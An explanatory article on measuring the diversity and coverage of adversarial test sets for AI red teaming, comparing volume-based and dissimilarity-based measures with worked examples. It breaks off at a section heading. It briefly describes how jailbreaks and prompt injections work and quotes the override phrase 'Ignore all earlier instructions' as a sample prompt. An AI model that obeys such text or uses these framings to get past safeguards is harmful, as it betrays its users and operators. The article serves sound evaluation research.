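# Measuring the coverage of adversarial test sets for AI systems with volume-based and dissimilarity-based diversity

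## What does it mean for an adversarial test set to be diverse, and when does it cover the attacks that matter?

An adversarial test set is a collection of prompts or attacks, written by people or generated by programs, that are meant to make an AI system fail. Developers, auditors and academic researchers use these sets to estimate how a system will behave when somebody tries to misuse or hijack it. The makers of a set often describe it as diverse or broad, and many support this with a number computed from the set itself. Some of these numbers are volume-based, which means they measure the size of the region that the prompts enclose or fill after a model has turned each prompt into a point in space. Others are dissimilarity-based and summarise how much the prompts differ from one another, pair by pair. It is unclear whether either kind of number measures how much of the space of possible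 attacks the set covers.

Most adversarial test sets come from red teaming, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The practice is older than AI, and according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), it began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking, without a technical protocol. An AI red team usually looks for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour. A prompt is an input to the system, such as text or an image, and an adversarial prompt is one meant to make the system fail. In a jailbreak, the user asks for something that the system's safeguards should block, in a form that gets around them, such as a request presented as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions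 in material that the system reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them.

General-purpose AI systems work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. Any test set therefore contains only a small share of the possible attacks, and people who read the results mostly want to know about the attacks it leaves out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment and lists as one of its challenges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

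### Success rate and breadth

The main result of a red-teaming study is usually the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge rules successful. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain strings in the output, or another language model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). For example, OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the success rate of an automated red-teaming model. In a replica of a published prompt-injection challenge, GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The post describes the attacks as increasingly diverse but gives no score for diversity.

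Two adversarial test sets can have the same attack success rate even if one repeats a single attack and the other covers many. Suppose one red team finds a trick that works nine times out of ten and sends it 1,000 times with small changes of wording, while another team tries 1,000 different techniques and 900 of them work. Both have a success rate of 90%. But the first team has found one weakness, which the developer may be able to correct with one fix, while the second has shown that the system has hardly any defence.

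Repeating a single prompt can produce the high rate without any breadth in the test set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, gives the example of a prompt that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If the tester sends it 392 times and counts the scenario as broken when any attempt works, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

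Real measurements also show that a search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), who describe Google's *ASPIRE* system for finding prompt-injection vulnerabilities, warn that a high success rate may come from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly, so they also measure diversity and coverage. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares ASPIRE's success rates with its counts of unique vulnerabilities. A search that only exploited weaknesses it had already found succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The two measures can also rank defences differently. Of the three defences ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities (18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard).

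Why breadth matters for safety in particular has a short formal statement, also from Damianakis and Psounis. Let C be the full set of attack classes, and let R_c(f) be the survival of system f against the best attacker who may use only class c. The system is as robust as its weakest class, so the figure of interest is the minimum of R_c(f) over C. A test that tries only some of the classes, a subset S, yields the minimum over S, and

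min over S of R_c(f) ≥ min over C of R_c(f).

If a system survives 95% of role-play attacks, 90% of encoded attacks and 30% of attacks that claim false authority, a test without the false-authority class gives a worst-case survival rate of 90%, when the true rate is 30%. Making more attempts within the tested classes doesn't fix this. The measured worst case equals the true one only if the tested classes include the weakest class, and nobody knows in advance which class that is. In one reported case, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, turn injection. The general attacker evidently hadn't fully exploited that technique.

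### Categories and points

To say anything about breadth, a researcher needs some way of telling when two attacks are different. There are two common ways.

One way to measure diversity is to sort the attacks into categories, such as types of harm or techniques. The result depends on who chooses the categories and what they sort by. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, so the same set of attacks can contain six kinds of attack or over a hundred, depending on which level is counted. Other taxonomies sort by the harm an attack would cause, and a set can cover many harms while using only one technique.

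The other way uses embeddings instead of labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text. The numbers act as coordinates, and texts that the model treats as similar lie close together. If a toy model with two coordinates put one prompt at (0, 0), a close paraphrase of it at (0, 1) and an unrelated attack at (6, 8), the straight-line distances from the first prompt would be 1 and 10. Real embeddings have far more coordinates, and researchers often compare the directions of the points instead of their straight-line distances, but the idea is the same. A test set's diversity can then be measured by how large a region its points occupy or how far apart they are on average. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 measures that start from such points. It also notes that an embedding can represent meaning or style, among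 other things, so the distance between two texts depends on what the embedding represents. Two prompts that ask for the same forbidden recipe, one in verse and one in computer code, may be close together in an embedding built around topic and far apart in one built around style.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Su and colleagues complain that authors in language technology call datasets diverse without saying which aspect of diversity they mean. The standard way to separate the aspects comes from science and technology policy. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared uses of the word across ecology, economics and other fields, and found that they all combine three properties:

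- Variety is the number of categories. How many types of thing do we have?
- Balance is how evenly the items fall into the categories. How much of each type do we have?
- Disparity is how different the categories are. How different from each other are the types?

Other things being equal, increasing any of them makes the whole more diverse. Suppose we have twelve jailbreak attacks and know only their category names. In role-play, the attacker asks the system to play a character; in encoding, the attacker writes the request in a cipher; in false authority, the attacker claims special permission; and in emotional appeal, the attacker pleads distress.

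| Set of twelve attacks | Contents | Variety | Balance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | role-play 4, encoding 4, false authority 4 | 3 | even | high |
| Wider | role-play 3, encoding 3, false authority 3, emotional appeal 3 | 4 | even | high |
| Lopsided | role-play 10, encoding 1, false authority 1 | 3 | uneven | high |
| Narrow | role-play as novelist 4, as film director 4, as game master 4 | 3 | even | low |

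The Even, Lopsided and Narrow sets all have the same number of categories. Adding a measure of balance separates the Lopsided set from the other two, but the Narrow set still scores the same as the Even one. In Stirling's ecological example, a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity is not enough on its own either. An energy supply that gets 90% from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources.

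Disparity also matters before the counting starts, because someone has to decide which differences deserve their own category. If a second researcher labels all twelve attacks in the Narrow set "role-play", its variety drops from three to one, even though the prompts haven't changed. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* also points out that variety cannot exceed the number of types in the classification. Nor do the labels show whether the four novelist prompts are four distinct stories or one story with the names swapped. Such differences among prompts with the same label are called within-category variation. Measures that work on embedded prompts detect some of this variation, which can be an advantage or a drawback.

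Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, because every formula has to weight them. A single diversity score for a test set therefore depends on how much an extra category counts relative to a more even spread, and the people who use the score usually have not examined that choice.

### Diversity is a property of the set, coverage a relation

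Everything so far concerns the attacks in the set and how they compare with each other. Coverage also depends on a reference space, which is a stated set of possible attacks against which to judge the test set. The Even set covers every category in a list containing only role-play, encoding and false authority, but 10% of a list of thirty techniques that includes those three. The twelve prompts are the same in both cases, so any score that depends only on the prompts is also the same.

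A test set can also have low diversity but good coverage. A developer who wants to check a new patch for one vulnerability has a narrow reference space. Twelve close variants of the old attack may cover that space well, even though they would get a low diversity score.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, a theoretical study of what a good diversity measure should do, explicitly use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably. This makes sense for applications such as generating candidate molecules, where a diverse collection is spread over the space of possible molecules and so covers more of it. They leave out measures that require the space of all possible objects because they find that requirement too restrictive. That is a fair choice for their purpose, but the measures they study take only the distances between pairs of objects in the collection as input, so they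 don't account for the space being covered.

If all the embedded prompts shift by the same amount in the same direction, the straight-line distances between them and the volume of the region around them stay the same. A diversity score that depends only on those quantities therefore doesn't change, even though the share of a fixed reference space that the prompts reach can fall from all of it to none. That share is what matters for a safety claim. A developer who reads "diverse" as "covers the attacks" doesn't know which attacks are missing, and the inequality above shows that one missing class can be enough to make the result badly wrong.

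Work on adversarial data also merges diversity with coverage. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Measuring Adversarial Datasets*, an early survey of metrics for such data, that a more diverse dataset usually covers a wider range of topics. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how people build datasets, and no formula guarantees it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming pipeline for AI agents, instead offers coverage as proof of diversity. The pipeline's first 500 successful attacks included all nine risk categories and all twelve attack strategies on its list. This shows variety relative to that list, but not how evenly the attacks fall across the categories or whether the nine risks are the right ones.

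*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) addresses that last doubt. Developers choose the harms in a benchmark beforehand, so attackers who work within it, human or automated, miss any harm the developers left out. Gaikwad calls this the threat-model coverage gap, and reports that non-English prompts exposed harms that English benchmarks had missed in a current open-weight model. Adding more English prompts to such a benchmark could raise its diversity score without exposing those harms.

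So a claim of coverage needs a stated reference, and the literature has three main ways of supplying one.

- Taxonomy coverage is the share of the categories in a stated list that a test set reaches.
- Ball coverage is the share of a stated reference space that lies within a chosen distance of at least one prompt.
- Sample coverage is the probability that the next attack drawn from the same source belongs to a type already seen.

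Published figures do not always fit these definitions exactly. Damianakis and Psounis report technique coverage as the fraction of categories with at least one *successful* injection. That suits their aim of finding many ways to break a target, but it counts a technique as uncovered even if the attacker tried hard to make it work, so a thorough test of a very robust system would score low. Readers who want to know what was tested also need the list of techniques tried. Other groups build the reference from documents. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), for example, starts from written safety policies and assesses its test cases both by the policy clauses they reach and by their distances in an embedding space.

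Testers with a fixed budget must also choose between breadth and depth, which a coverage figure can't settle. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab compares fifty red-teamers who each spend an hour across many attack categories with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. Both approaches take fifty hours, but the fifty red-teamers reach more of the attack surface, while the five experts produce the harder attacks needed to tell two strong systems apart. The chapter recommends a written test specification with a taxonomy, a minimum number of attacks per category and targets for difficulty. It concludes that without one, nobody can know what fraction of the attack surface the test covered.

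### From tested to untested attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing the tested attacks from drawing conclusions about a wider population. A 65% success rate describes the attacks in a study, but concluding that a system is unsafe, or that one attack method beats another, requires a stated distribution of attack goals from which the tested goals came. A diversity score, by itself, also describes only the prompts in the test set.

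How well a test result generalizes beyond those prompts depends partly on how rare the failure is. If one attack in a thousand from some source would cause serious harm, 1,000 independent draws from that source miss the harm about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). If the rate is one in a million, they miss it 99.9% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a general limit of this kind for evaluations with a fixed testing budget. Above a calculable harm rate, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is strong evidence of safety, but below that rate no passive benchmark of feasible size is enough. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and concluded that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

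The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, but a thousand rewordings of one trick are not independent. Diversity therefore matters, because a set of near-copies contains less information than its size suggests. But prompts can differ greatly from one another and still all come from the part of the attack space that the red team already knew about, so we can't infer from a high diversity score alone how the system would handle untested attacks.

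## How do volume-based measures work?

Ecologists measured diversity as a volume years before text researchers did. They describe each species by traits such as plant height, leaf area and seed weight, and use these values as coordinates, so a species is a point in trait space much as a prompt is a point in embedding space. The amount of trait space that a community occupies is called its functional richness. *Functional richness*, an overview of the indices used to measure this property, counts it as one of three major components of functional diversity. The overview also warns that the indices rest on different rationales, which can confuse field ecologists and lead them to misinterpret their results.

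One volume-based measure is the volume of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. Cornwell, Schwilk and Ackerly (2006) introduced it in *A trait-based test for habitat filtering* to test whether a habitat filters its plants, so that only species with certain traits survive there. Two years later, Villéger, Mason and Mouillot used the same volume to measure functional richness.

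Cornwell and colleagues tested for filtering by comparing the trait volumes of woody plant communities in California with a null model, which gives the volume to expect if communities form at random. They needed this baseline because a raw volume can't be judged large or small on its own. The real communities occupied less trait space than the null model predicted, which is consistent with filtering. A tester could do the same with prompts by comparing the hull volume of one red team's 200 prompts with the hull volumes of many random draws of 200 from a large pool of attacks. If the team's hull is smaller than nearly all the others, the team probably kept to one part of the pool. However, this method requires a reference space, which here is the pool of attacks.

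### Convex hull volume

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Carmona (2016) defines the convex hull as the smallest convex volume that contains a set of points. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. In symbols, the hull of n embedded prompts e₁, …, eₙ is the set of all their weighted averages,

α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ, where no α is negative and the α's add up to 1.

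A toy embedding with two coordinates might place five prompts at A (0, 0), B (6, 0), C (8, 4), D (2, 6) and E (3, 2). A, B, C and D are the corners of the hull, and E lies inside it. To find the area, we go round the corners anticlockwise and compute xy′ − x′y for each corner (x, y) and the next one (x′, y′).

- A to B: 0 × 0 − 6 × 0 = 0
- B to C: 6 × 4 − 8 × 0 = 24
- C to D: 8 × 6 − 2 × 4 = 40
- D to A: 2 × 0 − 0 × 6 = 0

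The area is half the sum, so 64 / 2 = 32.

E doesn't appear in this calculation. It could move anywhere inside the hull, or the red team could add a thousand more prompts there, and the area would still be 32. A prompt outside the hull increases the area. For example, a sixth prompt at (8, 0) adds a triangle of area 4, which brings the total to 36. B now lies on the straight edge between A and the new prompt, so it no longer affects the area.

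Adding a prompt can't lower the volume, because the convex hull of the larger set contains the hull of the smaller one. This is reasonable for a measure of how far a test set reaches. It also means that padding a set with near-copies carries no penalty, and that a set of 10,000 prompts will usually have a larger hull than a set of 100 from the same source.

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the prompts' embeddings, so a point halfway between a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt counts as occupied even if no prompt is near it. There may not be any text that the embedding model would place there.

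A set also needs enough points for its hull to have a volume. Because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions, any set of fewer than 385 prompts has a hull volume of zero in a 384-dimensional embedding. For larger sets, the obstacle is computing time. Su and colleagues found the direct calculation intractable in 384 dimensions, so they first used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. They then calculated the area of the hull in two dimensions.

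Another solution is to compute the hull only within the dimensions that the points span. *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on choosing datasets for testing recommender systems, does this with a method from earlier work by Reising. The result is a length for two points, an area for three and an ordinary volume for four (provided the points don't lie in fewer dimensions), so scores for sets of different sizes aren't in the same units. Owie interprets the score as spread within the spanned dimensions, not as strict coverage of the whole space. The first implementation returned a volume of zero for some valid high-dimensional shapes, and Owie had to correct it before the final evaluation.

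### Kernel-density hypervolumes

A convex hull cannot have holes or separate parts. In 2014, Blonder and colleagues introduced a more flexible shape to ecology, the kernel-density hypervolume. Constructing one takes five steps.

1. Place a kernel on each point. A kernel is a small mound of density centred on the point, for example a flat-topped box or a bell shape.
2. Choose the bandwidth, which is the width of the mounds.
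3. Add up the mounds and divide by the number of points. This gives an estimated density at every location.
4. Choose a threshold and keep only the region where the density is above it.
5. Measure the volume of that region. In more than a few dimensions programs usually estimate it from random points.

In a one-dimensional example, five prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and each has a box-shaped kernel that extends a distance h to either side. Each box adds 1/(5 × 2h) to the density, which is 0.1 if h is 1 and 0.025 if h is 4. The convex hull runs from 0 to 10 and has length 10.

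| h | Threshold | Region above the threshold | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −1 to 3, and 8 to 11 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 to 2, and 9 to 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −3 to 13 | 16 |

Raising the threshold removes places that only one kernel reaches, so the region shrinks to the crowded parts. Widening the kernels fills the gap between the two groups and extends the region well past the outermost prompts. The hypervolume of the same five prompts can be smaller or larger than their hull, and in one piece or two, depending on the threshold and kernel width the analyst picks.

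If the bandwidth h is very small or very large, the positions of the prompts barely affect the score. With h at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.04, each prompt covers a separate interval of length 0.2, as long as no two prompts are closer than 0.2. The five intervals then total 1 wherever the prompts lie, so the score reflects only the number of prompts. If the kernels are much wider than the whole set, they merge into a single region whose size depends mainly on h. The shape of the kernel matters less than the bandwidth, but a bell-shaped kernel has no sharp edge, so every small change in the threshold shifts the region's boundary.

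Unlike the hull volume, a hypervolume can fall when the set grows. In the case with h at 1 and the threshold at 0.15, if the red team adds three copies of the prompt at 1, the set has eight prompts and each kernel adds only 1/16, or 0.0625, to the density. Between 9 and 10, where two kernels overlap, the density is now 0.125. This is below the threshold, so that part drops out and the total length falls from 3 to 2. The added copies have removed the attacks at 9 and 10 from the score, even though both are still in the set.

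Some analysts set the threshold so that the region holds a fixed share of the total density, such as 95%. The region can still leave out rare attacks, since an isolated group with less than 5% of the prompts can fall outside it. An ecologist may want to leave out a stray specimen, but an isolated prompt in a test set may be the only attack of its kind.

### Volumes from similarities and standard deviations

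Su and colleagues describe two further measures that are also volumes, although neither involves a boundary around the points. One is the log-determinant of a similarity matrix. If each embedding is treated as an arrow from the origin, scaled to length 1, then two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and more span the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. If the arrows point in nearly the same direction, the shape is almost flat and its volume is close to zero.

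The similarity matrix lists the cosine similarity of every pair of arrows, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The determinant of this matrix equals the squared volume of the shape. For two prompts with similarity s, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and s in the other two places, so

determinant = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

If two prompts have a similarity of 0.6, the determinant is 0.64 and the parallelogram has an area of 0.8. If the similarity is 0.99, which is typical of a prompt and a light paraphrase, the area is about 0.14. The measure is the natural logarithm of the determinant, which is −0.45 for the first pair and −3.92 for the second.

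Each new arrow multiplies the determinant by the square of its distance from the space that the other arrows span. Because every arrow has length 1, this distance is at most 1, so adding a prompt can never raise the determinant. If a third prompt has a similarity of 0.6 to both members of the dissimilar pair, the determinant drops from 0.64 to 0.352. The volume of a hull, by contrast, can never fall when a prompt is added. Determinants for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, because the measure is biased towards the smaller set.

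An exact duplicate reduces the determinant to zero, and its logarithm to minus infinity. The same happens whenever there are more prompts than dimensions, because the arrows can no longer all point in independent directions. Su and colleagues had 10,000 texts in 384 dimensions, so they followed earlier work and added a small constant, 0.000001, to each diagonal entry of the matrix. The determinant is the product of the matrix's 10,000 eigenvalues, and at least 9,616 of them now equal that constant whatever the texts are. Together these contribute about −132,850 to the logarithm for every dataset of that size, so they don't affect how the datasets rank. The differences in score come from the other 384 eigenvalues, which describe how far the arrows extend along 384 perpendicular directions. The score therefore reflects the size of an ellipsoid fitted to the data more than the volume of a box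 whose edges are the prompts.

The geometric mean of standard deviations is an ellipsoid from the start. The standard deviation of a coordinate measures how far the prompts typically lie from their average on that coordinate. Use these deviations, σ₁ to σ_d, as the half-axes of an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to their product. The measure is

(σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ_d)^(1/d),

where the root converts the product into an average spread per axis. Anyone comparing published figures should check the formula, because different authors have published this measure as "Diversity" and as "Radius".

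In the example with prompts A to E, the standard deviations are 2.86 and 2.33, and their geometric mean is 2.58. Changes to the interior prompt E now affect this mean.

| Change to the five prompts | Convex hull area | Geometric mean of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2.58 |
| E moves from (3, 2) to (1, 1) | 32 | 2.72 |
| Five copies of E join the set | 32 | 1.85 |

A standard deviation averages over all the prompts, so moving any one of them generally changes it. The log-determinant also depends on every prompt, since each has its own row and column in the matrix. The hull depends only on the prompts at its corners. The standard deviation and log-determinant therefore depend less than the hull on any single extreme prompt, and more on how many prompts sit in the middle. If a red team adds a hundred ordinary attacks to a set with a few unusual ones, the standard deviations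 fall even though the unusual attacks remain.

This measure responds to every point, but it can miss gaps between them. Two tight groups of prompts far apart have large standard deviations, and the ellipsoid covers the empty space between them. The score can also mislead because it measures spread along each axis separately. Three prompts at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line and enclose no area, yet both coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the geometric mean is also 0.82. Conversely, if all the prompts have the same value on one coordinate, the score is zero, however much they vary on the others.

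Owie also takes from Reising a variant that avoids both problems by measuring the deviations only along directions in which the points vary. But the number of directions doesn't itself raise the score, so a set that varies strongly in a few directions can outscore a more compact one that varies in many.

### Ball coverage

Unlike the measures described so far, ball coverage needs a reference space. The score is the share of that space covered by balls of radius k centered on the prompts.

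With prompts at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, a radius of 1 and a reference space from 0 to 10, the balls cover the stretches from 0 to 3 and from 8 to 10, so coverage is 50%. If the reference space runs from −10 to 30, the balls cover 7 units out of 40, or 17.5%. The 7 units are the same region as in the first row of the hypervolume table, because a box-shaped kernel with a low threshold produces exactly a union of balls. Ball coverage also divides the size of that region by the size of the reference space.

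In two or more dimensions the balls overlap in complicated ways, so the share they cover is easier to estimate than to calculate. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, estimate it for synthetic personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people for a language model to play. The study measures the diversity of personas rather than attacks, but the geometry is the same.

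Each persona answers a questionnaire on a five-point scale, with questions grouped under two or three axes. One questionnaire, for example, asks how threatening and how promising people find advanced AI in the workplace. The persona's average answer on each axis becomes a coordinate, so the reference space is a square or a cube with known edges. A persona who finds AI very threatening and not at all promising is in one corner. The researchers scatter 10,000 random points over this space, and the fraction within distance k of at least one persona is the estimated coverage. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it uses random draws instead of an exact calculation. If the true coverage is 82%, the estimate has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points.

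The choice of radius, k, matters far more, because a single persona gets 100% coverage if k is large enough, and a thousand get almost none if it is tiny. To set k, Paglieri and colleagues generate an ideal population of N points with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. They then find the smallest radius at which the balls around those points cover at least 99% of the space. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the average radius. Coverage near 100% then means the personas fill the space about as well as N evenly spread points could.

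A drawback of the calibrated radius is that adding points to a set can lower its coverage, which cannot happen with a fixed radius. The calibrated radius shrinks as N grows, since a larger number of evenly spread points can cover the space with smaller balls. When the best generator produced 100 personas for each questionnaire instead of 25, its hull volume rose from 0.36 to 0.68 while its coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.59. The researchers attribute the fall to the metric and not to worse personas, which seems right. However, the figures for the two sizes may not be fully comparable. The hull volume of personas sampled at random from an existing dataset, Nemotron Personas, fell from 0.24 to 0.08 over the same change in size, although a larger random sample should normally enclose more.

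The two measures can also disagree when the number of personas stays the same. The researchers ran their best generator on three language models.

| Model that ran the generator | Convex hull volume | Ball coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The personas from Gemma had the smallest hull and the highest coverage. Paglieri and colleagues warn that a generator can maximise hull volume by placing a few extreme outliers and neglecting the interior. They therefore score each population on six measures, including the radius of the largest empty ball, which directly measures the biggest gap. The choice of measure also affected what the generators wrote. The generator with the best hull volume produced lists of first-person rules for how a character behaves, while the one with the best coverage produced third-person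 accounts of a character's core motives. If a red team selects its attacks by a single diversity score, that score will probably affect what the attacks look like too.

Ball coverage is harder to apply to prompts than to questionnaire answers. A text embedding space has no natural limits like the ends of a five-point scale, and most random points in it correspond to no text. Instead of random points, a tester can use embedded attacks from a large, stated pool and calculate the share that lie within k of a prompt in the test set, which measures coverage of that pool only. The distances are also less reliable. Paglieri and colleagues call embedding-based scores for open-ended text notoriously noisy, because they mix differences in meaning with differences in style and with incoherence. A prompt of random characters would have its own ball, which might cover part of the reference space without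 testing anything an attacker would try.

The five measures differ most in what counts as empty space.

| Measure | Inputs | Free parameters | What counts as empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull volume | Coordinates of the prompts, of which only the corners affect the result | None in the formula; the method of reducing dimensions, if the analyst uses one | Everything outside the hull, but no gap inside it |
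| Kernel-density hypervolume | Coordinates of all prompts | Kernel shape, bandwidth, threshold | Anywhere the density is below the threshold, including gaps between groups |
| Log-determinant | Similarities between all pairs of prompts | Similarity function, constant added to the diagonal | No particular location; the score falls when prompts share directions |
| Geometric mean of standard deviations | Standard deviation of each coordinate over all prompts | None in the formula; the result depends on the axes | Space outside an ellipsoid around the average prompt, but no gap inside it |
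| Ball coverage | Coordinates of all prompts and a reference space | Radius, distance function, number of random points | Any part of the reference space further than the radius from every prompt |

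## How do dissimilarity-based measures work?

A dissimilarity-based measure needs only a distance or similarity for each pair of prompts, not a region or a boundary. These numbers can come from embeddings, counts of shared words or human ratings. A set of n prompts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four prompts have 6 pairs and 10,000 prompts have almost 50 million. The measures differ in how they turn these numbers into one score.

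### Mean pairwise distance

The most direct measure is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between pairs of items in the test set. Su and colleagues call it the most commonly used embedding-based measure of diversity. Researchers usually compute it with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

Suppose a toy embedding places four prompts at P (1, 0), Q (0.8, 0.6), R (0.6, 0.8) and S (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two prompts is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. For Q and R this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

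| Pair | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| P and R | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P and S | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q and R | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Q and S | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R and S | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The distances add up to 2.24, so the mean over the six pairs is 0.37.

Some papers use a slightly different formula. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to get more varied ideas from crowds, counts each pair in both orders, includes the zero distance from each item to itself, and divides by n². For the four prompts this gives 4.48 / 16 = 0.28. The two formulas give almost equal results for large sets but can differ noticeably for small ones.

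A quicker way to get 0.28 is to average the four embeddings first. Their average is the point (0.6, 0.6), whose squared distance from the origin is 0.72, and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. This works for any set of embeddings of length 1, because the average of all n² similarities equals the squared length of the average embedding. So two sets of the same size have the same mean pairwise cosine distance if their average embeddings have the same length, even if the prompts are spread differently around those averages.

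### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures the overlap of words instead of distances between embeddings. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to detect mode collapse, in which a text generator produces only a narrow range of very similar outputs. It builds on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU computes the BLEU score of each text, with all the others as references, and averages the results. A higher Self-BLEU therefore means less diversity.

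A test set might contain the three prompts "Write a story about a locked safe", "Write a poem about a locked safe" and "Ignore all earlier instructions". Six of the seven words in the first prompt also occur in the second, as do four of its six two-word sequences. If we count sequences of up to two words, the first prompt's BLEU score is the geometric mean of these two fractions, √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. The second prompt also scores 0.76. The third shares no words with the others and scores 0. Self-BLEU is the average of the three scores, 0.50.

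If the red team replaces the poem prompt with "Compose one tale concerning some sealed strongbox", Self-BLEU falls to 0, even though the new prompt only rewords the story prompt. Su and colleagues point out that measures of this type capture only surface variation. A program that swaps in synonyms can make a test set look very diverse without adding any new attacks.

The Self-BLEU score also depends on the length of the word sequences. When Zhu and colleagues compared text generators, RankGAN looked less diverse than TextGAN for sequences of up to two words (0.959 compared with 0.942, where a higher score means less diversity), but more diverse for sequences of up to five words (0.618 compared with 0.746). Zhu and colleagues designed Self-BLEU to detect mode collapse, but the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions reports that it is weak at this.

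Self-BLEU counts a word sequence as a match if it occurs in any of the other texts, so it isn't quite an average over pairs. A larger set offers more chances of a match, so its Self-BLEU tends to be higher. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a common workaround: draw a random subset of k texts from each set and compare the scores of the subsets. Sampling also saves time, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the set's size. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls the full calculation intractable for large collections.

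### Rao's quadratic entropy

Mean pairwise distance gives every prompt the same weight. Ecologists more often have a list of species and the share of the community that each one makes up. For data of this kind they use Rao's quadratic entropy, after C. R. Rao, who wrote about it in 1982. If type i has share pᵢ, and types i and j have dissimilarity dᵢⱼ, then

Q = the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all i and j.

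*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (Eguchi, 2026) describes Q as the expected dissimilarity between two species drawn independently from the community. Both draws can give the same species, in which case their dissimilarity is zero.

For example, a test set might contain 50% role-play, 30% emotional appeal and 20% encoding. Role-play and emotional appeal both rely on a story, so suppose that their dissimilarity is 0.4, while encoding has a dissimilarity of 1 from each of them. Then

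Q = 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.44,

where the 2 is there because each pair can come up in either order.

If every pair of types has a dissimilarity of 1, Q is the probability that two random draws are of different types. This is the Gini–Simpson index, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. In the example, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The index depends only on variety and balance. Q also reflects the resemblance between role-play and emotional appeal, so it is lower, at 0.44.

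If each prompt is its own type with share 1/n, Q equals the version of mean pairwise distance that divides by n². For prompts P to S with cosine distance, Q is again 0.28.

With squared straight-line distance, Q is twice the total variance. To see why, write zᵢ for the position of type i and expand the squared distance between two positions as |zᵢ|² + |zⱼ|² − 2 zᵢ·zⱼ. After weighting by the shares and adding up, each of the first two terms gives the average of |z|², and the last gives twice the squared length of the mean position m. So

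Q = 2 × (average of |z|² − |m|²),

and the bracket is the average squared distance from the mean, which equals the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The five prompts A to E from the convex hull example have variances of 8.16 and 5.44, so Q is 2 × 13.6 = 27.2. Q adds the variances, whereas the geometric mean of standard deviations multiplies them, so a coordinate on which all the prompts agree has no effect on Q.

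### Effective numbers

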